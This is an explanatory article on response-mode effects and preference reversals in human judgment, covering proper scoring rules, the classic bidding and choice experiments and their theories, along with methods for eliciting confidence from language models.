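# How the form of a question changes the answer: response-mode effects in human judgment and the elicitation of credences from language models

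## Credences, answer formats and what should stay the same

Response-mode effects are changes in a judgment caused by the form in which the judge has to answer. A judge can report a probability as a percentage, as odds or as a range, and a preference as a choice or as a price. In principle these are different ways of reporting the same thing, but the answers often disagree, sometimes by enough to change what someone does.

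Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of prostate cancer as 12% on a form that asks for a percentage, but, with the same file, writes 3 to 7, or 30%, on a form that asks for odds. The patient has decided to have a biopsy if the risk is 20% or more. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on how to evaluate medical tests, uses this threshold as an example. It means that he counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At 12%, skipping the biopsy has an expected harm of 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 and having it has an expected harm of 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, so he skips it. At 30%, the figures are 1.20 and 0.70, so he has the biopsy, even though his health and wishes are the same.

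### Belief as a number

The doctor is trying to report a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, the philosopher Jackson gives the examples of a credence of about 0.8 in going to the gym later today and about 0.9999 in the sun rising tomorrow. Some early theorists identified credence with betting behavior, so that a credence of 0.8 in rain is a willingness to pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. Most philosophers have since moved away from this view. A well-known counterexample is a Zen monk who is sure which mountain stands across the valley but has no preferences, and therefore no price for any bet. Jackson still allows that betting can be a useful but imperfect guide to what someone believes.

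Elicitation means getting a judge, human or machine, to report a credence or a preference. The response mode, or format, is the form the answer must take. For beliefs, the psychologist Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, described two general methods. One is to ask for a number from 0 to 100. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 30% then means that rain is as likely as drawing a red ball from a box of 30 red and 70 green ones. The other is to offer bets with equal prizes on A and on B, and infer that the person thinks A is more probable if they would rather bet on A. This method avoids relying on people's reports about their own minds, but it assumes that they care only about how uncertain a bet is and not about where the uncertainty comes from. Daniel Ellsberg had already shown in 1961 that people would rather bet on drawing red from a box they know to be half red than from a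 box of unknown mixture. Tversky also found that people like betting on subjects they feel they know. So the number a person gives and the bet they choose can disagree even when the belief behind them is the same.

Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference or credence. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, explains it with an analogy to weighing. A pan balance compares two objects directly and a sliding scale weighs each alone, but both put the objects in the same order. If choices and prices measured preference this way, they would also rank options in the same order.

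Procedure invariance is easy to confuse with description invariance, the requirement that equivalent wordings of a problem lead to the same answer. Violations of description invariance are framing effects, which Kahneman and Tversky made famous in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984). *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), which tests advice from language models, uses the pair "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". That pair changes only the wording of the facts, whereas the doctor's two forms change only the form of the answer.

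Equivalent answers need not be identical. A doctor who writes 12% on one form and ticks "10 to 20%" on another has not contradicted herself. Prices are harder to judge, because a price for a gamble depends on the person's taste for risk as well as on the odds. The usual benchmark is the gamble's expected value, the average result over many plays. One gamble from Slovic's early experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein gave a 0.3 chance of winning $16 and a 0.7 chance of losing $4, so its expected value is 0.3 × 16 − 0.7 × 4 = $2. A cautious person may reasonably pay less than that. Procedure invariance requires only that the same person's choices and prices rank gambles in the same order. Experimenters often test this with pairs of bets that have similar expected values, such as an 8/9 chance of $4 (worth $3.56) and a 1/9 chance of $40 (worth $4.44). With such pairs they found preference reversal,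 in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

### What makes a set of probabilities good

When two formats give different numbers, we can compare them on several criteria, and a format can improve answers on one while making them worse on another.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the claims a well-calibrated judge puts at 80%, about 80% turn out true. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. A judge can have one without the other. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts by the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time; when they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. Their probabilities were much too high, but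 they could tell wet periods from dry ones. A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on three days in ten, is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because if events given an 80% chance reliably happen half the time, a reader can treat "80%" as 50%.

Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability. Someone who gives rain a 40% chance, wind 30% and both together 10% has to give "rain or wind" 60%. We can check coherence without knowing what happened, so it is the only one of these tests available for events decades away. It is also a weak test, since coherent numbers can still be badly wrong.

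Brier was also worried about honesty. Forecasters who know how their bosses will grade them may state whatever earns the best grade, a habit Brier called "hedging". The remedy was a score under which the honest number is also the best one to give. In its now common form the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. (Brier's original version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

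Suppose a judge believes that rain has a 70% chance and reports some number r. With probability 0.7 it rains and the penalty is (1 − r)²; with probability 0.3 it stays dry and the penalty is r². The expected penalty is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)².

The 0.21 is there whatever the judge does, because the weather is uncertain. The rest is zero only at r = 0.7. Compare a penalty that uses the plain gap without squaring it:

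| Reported chance of rain | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty, squared gap | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Expected penalty, plain gap | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Under the plain gap, a judge who believes 70% gets the best expected score by claiming certainty. The squared gap is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this as a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the forecast they believe. The squared gap is also strictly proper, because no other report does as well. This assumes that the judge has a credence to report. A proper scoring rule gives a judge a reason to report a credence honestly, but it is much less clear what it can do for someone who has not formed one yet.

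### Three ways to read a probability from a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain the process with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The model uses that text to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and might get "David". It adds "David" to the end of the text and runs the model again, and this time might pick "Fincher". It produces longer answers by repeating these steps.

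Researchers can use three readouts, or ways to get a probability from a model. The most direct is the token probability. For example, a researcher asks the model whether it is true or false that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and looks up the probability the model gives to "True" as the next token. Some of the probability usually goes to tokens other than "True" and "False", so *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False". If the model gives 0.60 to "True" and 0.20 to "False", this method gives 0.75.

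This method takes little computation, but it has become harder to use. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the first token is not the probability of the final answer, a limitation that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) states. The company that runs the model also has to release the probabilities. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing models, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return them. But *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used only written confidence for its two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

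Agreement among samples needs no such access. The researcher asks the same question many times and counts how often each answer comes back. If "David Fincher" comes back in 95 of 100 runs, the estimated credence is 95%. But the count depends on temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities of the possible answers more or less even. If a model gives one answer 75% of the time and its only rival 25% at temperature 1, the same model gives them 90% and 10% of the time at temperature 0.5, and about 63% and 37% at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is to sample from all tokens at temperature 1, the usual setting in training. They add that nobody has yet explained why the spread of answers should track a credence even then.

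The last readout is a number the model writes, such as "75%", when the researcher asks how confident it is. This works with any model, and it comes closest to what a survey does with people. It also brings back the question of format, because there are many ways to ask. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses a prompt that asks for a number between 0.0 and 1.0 after the answer. One of the prompts in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* asks for a percentage before the model has tried the problem. The written number can also change from one run to the next, because its tokens are sampled.

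Researchers now often use all three together, as in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that studies disagree about which is best. There is also a more basic doubt about whether a model has a credence to measure. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make the question testable. They ask a model 16 differently framed questions about each case, use some of the answers to infer one unobserved number, a latent belief, and test how well it predicts the other answers. The same idea works for people, and it helps to distinguish three explanations of why answers change with the format.

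### Noise, distortion or construction

The mildest explanation is that the judge has a stable belief and reports it with random error. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) shows that such error can shift the average report. In its model, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each one with some small probability d. If the true figure is P, the average report is P + d − 2dP. This is closer to 50% than P is, so noise alone raises low estimates and lowers high ones.

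Noise could account for the doctor's answers if odds are much harder to handle than percentages. If the belief is really 5%, an error rate of 8% on the percentage form gives an average report of 12%, and an error rate of 28% on the odds form gives 30%. But then a patient whose true risk is 95% should get about 88% on the percentage form and 70% on the odds form. If the odds form instead raised the reports for high risks as well as low ones, that would count against noise. The addition rule from the rain-and-wind example provides another check. Noise biases all four estimates, but the errors cancel in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should still average zero. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that the average for people's answers was very close to zero.

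Alternatively, the belief may be stable and the format may distort the answer. Each format would then turn beliefs into answers in its own regular way. The gap between formats should run in a consistent direction and persist however often the question is repeated, so averaging more answers on the odds form would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Both formats should also rank cases in the same order, so a patient who looks riskier on one form should look riskier on the other. Somebody who learned how the two scales correspond could convert between them. Smolin and Wilder looked for this in models by stating one decision rule in three ways: as a probability threshold, as how much worse one kind of error is than another, and as a bet. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, the same as for the biopsy. Weaker models often acted only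 at a higher latent belief when the question was posed as a bet. Such shifts were largely absent in the strongest models they tested.

Bets are more complicated because they have both a chance of winning and a prize. A format that shifts weight from one to the other can reverse a person's ranking of two bets even if their view of each chance and prize stays the same. A preference reversal therefore does not by itself show that the person had no preference beforehand, since the format may have distorted an existing one.

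The third explanation makes that stronger claim, that the judge forms the belief or preference only when the question is asked. Slovic quotes an old joke about baseball umpires, one of whom says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic has in mind choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and would not say the same of the multiplication table. Tversky extends the idea from preferences to beliefs. If it is right, answers should depend on what the question brings to mind. Earlier questions should affect answers to later ones, the effects should be largest on unfamiliar topics, and no fixed conversion between formats should work for long. Averaging across formats might still produce a useful forecast, but it would not recover a probability that the judge already had in mind.

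This is easier to test in language models than in people, because a researcher can stop a model partway through its reasoning and restart it from the same point many times. Smolin and Wilder did this with Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, neither of them among the strongest models. They sampled five stretches of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability several times after each stretch. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with the stretch of reasoning that came before, which looks as if the models constructed their answers while reasoning. But answers that followed one stretch also helped predict answers that followed another, so the answers had a stable component too. A mixture of the two seems more likely than either alone.

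The distortion account becomes impossible to refute if each format may distort a belief in any way, because a single hidden number can then fit any behavior, as Smolin and Wilder point out. They therefore require that a stronger belief never make the corresponding action less likely. A fair test on the doctor would need a similar restriction. It would also need repeated answers on both forms for many patients, some at high risk and some at low, because the two answers of 12% and 30% fit all three explanations.

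## Experiments in which people choose one bet but price the other higher

Preference reversals were predicted before they were observed. In 1968 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, reported that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices they put on bets depended mostly on the sums of money. It should then be possible to construct a pair of bets in which people choose one but price the other higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in three experiments, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

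One bet in each pair offered a likely win of a modest sum, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a larger prize at worse odds, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These two bets have almost the same expected value, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected many people to choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

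In the first experiment, 173 male students chose from pairs like this one and then did about an hour of other work. Next they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and wrote down the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the likely win about half the time, but they priced the large-prize bet higher 88% of the time. For 127 of the students, every likely-win choice was contradicted by a higher price for the other bet. The students had also reported fairly strong preferences when choosing. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), the likely-win choices they later contradicted averaged 3.10, and those they stuck to averaged 3.06.

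Sellers tend to ask for more than buyers offer, so in their second experiment Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 66 students for the most they would pay to play each bet. Reversals became less common. The sellers had asked, on average, $3.56 more than expected value for the large-prize bets, whereas the buyers offered slightly less than expected value. Across the 49 pairs of bets, students chose the likely win 73% of the time when the large-prize bet carried the bigger possible loss, and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. The size of the losses did not affect which bet they priced higher. The relative size of the prizes affected prices (a correlation of 0.55 across the pairs) but not choices (−0.03).

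### A procedure that rewards an honest price

So far nobody had played a bet or had any reason to name an honest price. For the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had published in 1964. It works like this:

1. The participant owns a bet and states the lowest price they would sell it for.
2. The experimenter draws an offer at random, in this case by spinning a roulette wheel and looking up the number in a table.
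3. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the participant sells the bet and receives the offer, not the stated price.
4. If the offer is lower, the participant keeps the bet and plays it.

A seller gains nothing by misstating her price, because the stated price determines only whether she sells, not how much she receives. Suppose a bet is worth 400 points to her. If she asks for 550 and the offer is 500, she keeps the bet and misses a gain of 100 points. If she asks for 300 and the offer is 350, she sells at a loss of 50 points. Misstating her price makes no difference when the offer falls outside the gap between her true and stated prices.

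The procedure rewards honest prices just as a proper scoring rule rewards honest credences. If every offer from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, a person who states a price s for a bet whose true value is v loses an average of (s − v)²/2000 points. This is a squared gap, like the Brier score, so the loss from a small exaggeration is small. Someone who asks for 550 when the bet is worth 400 loses about 11 points on average, which gives them little reason to think hard about the price.

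Fourteen students took part, one at a time. They chose between the bets in each of six pairs three times and priced each bet three times, and before every final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones. Then they played the bets for up to $8. In their 84 final decisions, they made the predicted reversal 27 times and the opposite one 4 times. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated what random slips could produce and rejected slips as the sole explanation in all three experiments. But their test treats this experiment's 84 decisions as independent, even though they came from only 14 people.

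### The money pump

Eleven of the 14 had made at least one predicted reversal, and the experimenter tried to talk them out of it. A half-hour interview, of which Lichtenstein and Slovic released an edited transcript, concerned these two bets:

- Bet A has an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise loses 150. Its expected value is (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150)/36, or about 385.
- Bet B has a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise loses 100. Its expected value is (35 × 400 − 1 × 100)/36, or about 386.

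The student chose B all three times, but he priced A at 500, 650 and finally 550, and B at 400 every time. When Lichtenstein asked why he had bid less for the bet he preferred, he said that he had bid as high as he could. This was true in a sense, because B never pays more than 400, while the price of A could go far higher. Even 400 was too much for B, since a sure 400 is better than a bet that pays 400 at best.

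Lichtenstein then showed him how a trader could profit from these answers, a scheme known as a money pump. She sells him A for 550 points, the price he put on it. He prefers B, so she gives him B in exchange for A. Then she buys B back for 401 points, one more than he had asked for it. She has both bets again, he is 149 points poorer, and she can repeat the trades.

"I'm losing money," the student said after the swap. He laughed at his own reasoning and agreed that the pattern "ain't so good", but he could not find an answer to change. If he priced A below 400, he would be selling it for less than he felt it was worth, "just to make myself look rational". If he chose A, he would give up the bet he would be happier playing. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after they had seen the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

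The money pump can fail at its first step, because the student had said he would sell A for 550, not that he would buy it for that much, and people usually pay less as buyers than they demand as sellers. The trader makes money only if the most the student would pay for A is more than the least he would take for B. This student agreed to pay 550, but a warier one could have refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not think that reversals had to be irrational. A rough way of pricing bets saves effort, and few people outside the laboratory are in a position to exploit its errors.

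### From students to gamblers

In the same year, *Inconsistent Preferences among Gambles* (Lindman, 1971) reported similar reversals with imaginary money, including for bets that lose on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the experiment at the Four Queens casino in downtown Las Vegas, with a professional dealer running the game. They reported the results in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), which they published in a journal the following year. Players bought 250 chips, mostly at 5 or 10 cents each, chose from 20 pairs of bets and then priced all 40 bets under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. Forty-four people, seven of them dealers, completed 53 games. Their results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75.

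The table shows how often people went on to contradict each kind of choice.

| Experiment | Prices asked for | Likely-win choices followed by a higher price for the large prize | Large-prize choices followed by a higher price for the likely win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Students, second experiment | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Students, third experiment | Selling, real | 56% | 11% |
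| Las Vegas, favorable bets | Selling, real | 81% | 10% |

Half of the casino pairs were unfavorable bets, which players would want to pay to avoid. In one pair, the first bet had a 2/12 chance of winning 3 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 9, and the second had a 9/12 chance of winning 21 and a 3/12 chance of losing 91. Both lose 7 chips on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic included such pairs to rule out the explanation that people in the earlier experiments asked high prices because they like to gamble and wanted to keep their bets. People who like to gamble would pay less to get rid of a bet, but Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that players would pay too much to get rid of the one with the large loss. When players had chosen the large-loss bet, they still priced it as the worse of the two 76% of the time. When they had chosen the other bet, they priced that one as worse 20% of the time.

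The result for unfavorable bets is less secure than the one for favorable bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic left out 182 of the 530 unfavorable pairs, mainly because the player had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. In 134 of those pairs, the large-loss bet had the positive price, the reverse of the bias they expected. They left out only 46 of the favorable pairs.

### An attempt to discredit the effect

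Economic theory assumes that choices and prices come from the same preferences, so economists had good reason to look for a mistake in the experiments. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, said they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They tested whether the effect came from a lack of real stakes or from participants misunderstanding the task, and found that neither explained it. Kim and Hoffman (2018), in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, give rates of 56% for the predicted reversal and 11% for the opposite one in Grether and Plott's data. Real money, if anything, made the reversals more frequent. Grether and Plott concluded that the data, taken at face value, suggested that people were not maximizing anything even in very simple choices.

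Grether and Plott showed that money does not make reversals go away, but it may still change what causes them. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalyzed existing experiments in *Preference Reversals* and found that incentives for honest answers bring choices and prices closer together overall. Answers given under such incentives fit a model in which people have stable preferences and make random errors. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that answers about purely hypothetical bets do not fit this model, but that answers do fit it when the bets are played out, even if no one is paid.

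### Ratings and delayed payments

Reversals occur even when people judge every bet alone in both formats. Goldstein and Einhorn found in 1987 that people rate the bet with the likely win as more attractive but ask a higher selling price for the bet with the large prize. The lack of a comparison during pricing therefore cannot fully explain reversals, although one of the students in 1971 said that the large-prize bet had seemed different when priced alone "because it wasn't being compared with something."

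*A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals* (Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum, 1992) compared ratings with buying prices. Groups of about 40 students at Berkeley either rated the attractiveness of bets from 0 to 80 or stated the most they would pay to play them. The bets had no losses and combined six chances of winning with six prizes. For instance, a 94% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $56.70 both had an expected value of about $2.80. The bets ranked differently by rating than by price. Each student used only one format, so the difference is between groups and doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent.

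The effect also occurs without gambles. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked people to imagine choosing between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. A majority (57%) chose the earlier payment, but many then said that the later one was worth more in immediate cash, and the reversal rate for this pair was 49%. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, used the same pair in pounds and asked each question four times, with other tasks in between. They found similar levels of reversal even after allowing for how much each person's answers varied.

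### Whether markets and practice remove it

Plott later suggested that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, which would mean that reversals fade with experience. Some experimenters have tested a version of this idea by actually running the money pump, taking money from people whose prices and choices conflict. Reversals then become rarer. But in an ordinary market, people would lose money this way only if some trader knew both their prices and their choices and could get them to make every trade in the loop.

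Auctions are a fairer test. Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in a second-price auction. The winner trades at the runner-up's price, so bidders gain nothing by misstating their own, as in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. In the first round the usual reversals appeared, whether or not real money was at stake. After five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices, and the predicted reversal was no longer more common than the opposite one. Five rounds of individual pricing did not have the same effect, so repetition alone cannot explain the improvement. Most surveys ask each question only once, so their respondents are in the same position as first-round bidders.

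Kim and Hoffman had 42 students watch each bet played ten times before answering, and compared them with 35 who had watched nothing. The predicted reversal occurred in 56% of likely-win choices without the demonstration (9 of 16, leaving out ties) and 27% with it (7 of 26). The corresponding rates for the opposite reversal were 14% and 10%. The numbers are small, and some students seem to have misunderstood the pricing. Those who had watched the bets and chosen the likely win set an average selling price of $5.16 for it, although it could never pay more than $4.

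Feedback can also make people overcorrect. Kim and Hoffman cite an experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) in which the bets were played after each round of decisions. People who had chosen the large-prize bet then began to price it below the likely-win bet, so the opposite reversal became more common. People can therefore be quite inconsistent even when reversals are equally common in both directions.

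## Why choices and prices disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that people price a bet by starting from its prize, as the student they interviewed seems to have done. People then lower that number to allow for the chance of not winning, but not by enough. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment. It favors a bet with a $16 prize over one with a $4 prize. Choosing between the two bets requires no starting number, so the chances of winning can count for more.

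### Answers in the same units as the prize

A broader explanation is scale compatibility, the hypothesis that people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as their answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so prizes should influence prices more than choices. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky suggest that this happens because converting between units takes effort and introduces error, and because the format of an answer may draw attention to information in the same form.

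They tested the idea on predictions, where taste for risk plays no part. Seventy-seven Stanford students saw the 1986 market value, in dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of twelve companies. Half of the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. The 1986 dollar figure carried 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions but only 32% in the rank predictions. On average, students predicting dollar values put Chevron ahead of Dow Chemical ($21.3 billion to $20.5 billion), while those predicting ranks put it behind (30th to 26th).

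Anchoring could produce this too, if people started from whichever number was already in the right units. So Slovic and colleagues ran another test in which nobody had to give a number. They described pairs of students, one with a better grade in one course and the other with a better class rank in another, and asked who would do better in history. People picked the student with the better grade 56% of the time when the question was about history grades, and 49% when it was about history rank. When other people had predicted the grades and ranks as numbers, the figures were 58% and 42%. Scale compatibility can therefore affect judgments without an anchor, but the gap between the two questions was less than half as large when nobody gave a number, so anchoring probably adds to the effect.

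The same reasoning predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. Slovic and colleagues replaced cash with prizes such as movie passes and a week in Hawaii. Choices hardly changed, but people less often put the higher price on the large-prize bet, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Some reversals should remain, because people can still estimate what a trip is worth in dollars. In an experiment on delayed payments, reversals fell from 52% to 11% when people rated each payment from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it.

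Scale compatibility does not explain everything. In another experiment, 200 people chose between bets, priced them, and filled in missing numbers, such as the chance of winning $125 that would be as attractive as a 33/36 chance of winning $50. Anyone who answers more than 18/36 should prefer the $50 bet to an 18/36 chance of $125. The table shows how often responses in each format favored the bet more likely to win. The large prizes were about 25 times the small ones.

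| Format | Small prizes | Large prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between the bets | 71% | 80% |
| Filling in a missing chance of winning | 72% | 74% |
| Filling in a missing prize | 50% | 48% |
| Pricing each bet | 29% | 56% |

Filling in a chance favors the likely-win bet and filling in a prize favors the other, as scale compatibility predicts. But people favored the likely-win bet about as often when choosing as when filling in a chance. Scale compatibility alone doesn't explain this, because a choice has no units and so choices should fall well between the two. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there was also a prominence effect, in which the most important attribute counts for even more in choice than in filling in a number. They took that attribute to be the chance of winning, but had seen no reason to think so before they had these results, so this part of the explanation is less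 secure.

### A weight that changes with the format

Both effects fit into a model called contingent weighting, in which the weight of an attribute depends on the format. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, write the value of a chance p of winning an amount a as

U = log p + α log a.

Here α is the weight of the prize relative to the chance of winning, and it is larger in pricing than in choice. Take a 35/36 chance of $4 and an 11/36 chance of $16. The likely-win bet has the higher value if

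log(35/36) + α log 4 > log(11/36) + α log 16.

This simplifies to α < log(35/11) / log 4, or about 0.83. Someone whose α is below 0.83 when choosing and above it when pricing will choose the likely-win bet but put a higher price on the other bet.

The model also predicts which bet's price will differ most from its value in choice. A sure sum has a p of 1, so the sure sum worth as much as a bet is a × p^(1/α). Kim and colleagues estimated an average α of 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices, in an experiment with other bets. With those weights, the likely-win bet is worth $3.86 in choice and $3.89 in pricing, and the large-prize bet is worth $3.43 in choice and $5.06 in pricing. The format hardly affects the likely-win bet because its p is already close to 1.

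### Using a sum of cash to find the cause

Alternatively, the prices may be accurate and the choices circular. Someone might prefer the likely-win bet to the large-prize bet, the large-prize bet to $3.85 in cash, and the cash to the likely-win bet. Regret theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s, allows such intransitive preferences. In this theory, people especially dislike missing out on a large gain. Taking $3.85 could mean missing out on more than $12 if the alternative is the $16 bet, but only 15 cents if it is the $4 bet.

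Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell these explanations apart. They added a fixed cash amount to each pair of bets and had people choose between the cash and each bet. Suppose someone chooses the likely-win bet but prices it at $3.70 and the large-prize bet at $5. If the cash amount is $3.85, there are four possible results:

| Large-prize bet or $3.85? | Likely-win bet or $3.85? | Cause of the reversal |
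|---|---|---|
| Bet | Cash | Intransitive choices |
| Cash | Cash | Large-prize bet overpriced |
| Bet | Bet | Likely-win bet underpriced |
| Cash | Bet | Both mispriced |

One study used 18 sets, each with two bets and a cash amount. Slovic and colleagues report that intransitive choices and underpricing of the likely-win bet each accounted for less than 10% of reversals. So in more than 80% of reversals, people overpriced the large-prize bet, sometimes while also underpricing the other. When Tversky and colleagues fitted the weighting model to data from 179 people, α was larger in pricing than in choice for 87% of them.

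In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) point out two weaknesses in this test. The payment rule rewarded people for pricing the bets in the right order, but not for getting the amounts right, so it is risky to conclude that any price was too high. And a single preset amount of cash reveals intransitive choices only if it falls in the right range for the person choosing.

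Loomes and Pogrebna therefore asked 184 people to choose between sure amounts from £4 to £11 and each of two bets, a 0.8 chance of £12 and a 0.25 chance of £50. Each person made every choice four times, interspersed with other choices. A bet's value to a person was the sure amount at which they took the bet half the time. These values conflicted with people's choices between the two bets in only 13 cases, 12 of them in the usual direction. Intransitive preferences may exist, and *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports some, but they are too rare to explain most reversals.

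The same 184 people also valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider. This time the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure gave them a reason to get the amounts right. Going by each person's median answer, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the opposite direction. Of the 117, 85 valued the £50 bet at more than £12, the most the other bet could pay, and still chose the other bet all eight times. On average, people valued the £50 bet at £18.32 on the slider and £6.55 in their choices. For the £12 bet, the figures were £8.87 and £8.18. People overpriced both bets relative to their choices, the £12 bet only slightly, which fits the weighting model better than the underpricing that Tversky and colleagues reported.

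### Where people look, and how they arrive at a price

The format of a question might change more than the weights people give to chances and prizes. In the change-of-process theory of Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum, people combine chances and prizes differently in different formats, perhaps adding them in one and multiplying them in another. In Goldstein and Einhorn's 1987 expression theory, people evaluate a bet the same way each time but use different rules to translate the result into a price, a rating or a choice. If only the translation changed, people would have no obvious reason to study the bets differently in different formats.

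Kim and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 people who made 100 choices and priced 100 bets, with real money at stake. People looked slightly more often at the chances of winning when choosing (an average of 4.3 looks at the chance and 3.9 at the prize) and at the prizes when pricing (6.1 and 6.7). This suggests that the format affects how people take in the information as well as how they report their answer. But the shift is small, and the experiment does not show whether people weigh prizes more because they look at them more, or look at them more because they weigh them more. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether reversals become less common when people are made to look equally at chances and prizes.

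Some theorists think people price a bet by mentally comparing it with one sum after another until they can no longer tell which they prefer. If so, people whose choices imply a high value for a bet should also price it high. Loomes and Pogrebna found only a weak relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.31 for the £12 bet and 0.17 for the £50 one. Yet the correlation between people's prices for two different large-prize bets was 0.92. Most people seem to have a consistent way of pricing that has little to do with how they choose. Pricing also takes longer. In the eye-tracking experiment, people took 6.9 seconds to price one bet and 4.3 seconds to choose between two. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that pricing delayed payments also took longer than choosing between them.

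### How much random error can explain

Reversals in the usual direction far outnumber the opposite kind, but random error could produce such an imbalance, as Loomes and Pogrebna show with an example. In it, 100 people are indifferent between the two bets and value both at the same sum, but their answers vary, especially about the large-prize bet. Offered a somewhat larger sum instead, they still take the large-prize bet 27% of the time and the likely-win bet 7% of the time. A circle in the usual direction means choosing the likely-win bet over the large-prize bet, the large-prize bet over the sum, and the sum over the likely-win bet. The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3%, so these people appear to have a systematic bias even though their preferences are consistent.

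Errors in prices can be lopsided as well. Nobody can sensibly price a bet with a $4 prize above $4, but an unsure person can price a bet with a $16 prize at anything up to $16. MacCrimmon and Smith pointed this out in 1986 and noted that the asymmetry might reverse if people priced bets in probabilities.

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested two response formats with 60 people. In one format, people owned a bet and stated the least cash they would accept for it. In the other, they owned cash and stated the lowest chance of winning a prize that they would accept in exchange. Collins and James compared the results with a model in which people have stable preferences but make errors.

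| Pricing format | Usual reversals, observed | Usual reversals, predicted | Opposite reversals, observed | Opposite reversals, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 45% | 21% | 3% | 20% |
| Probability | 17% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

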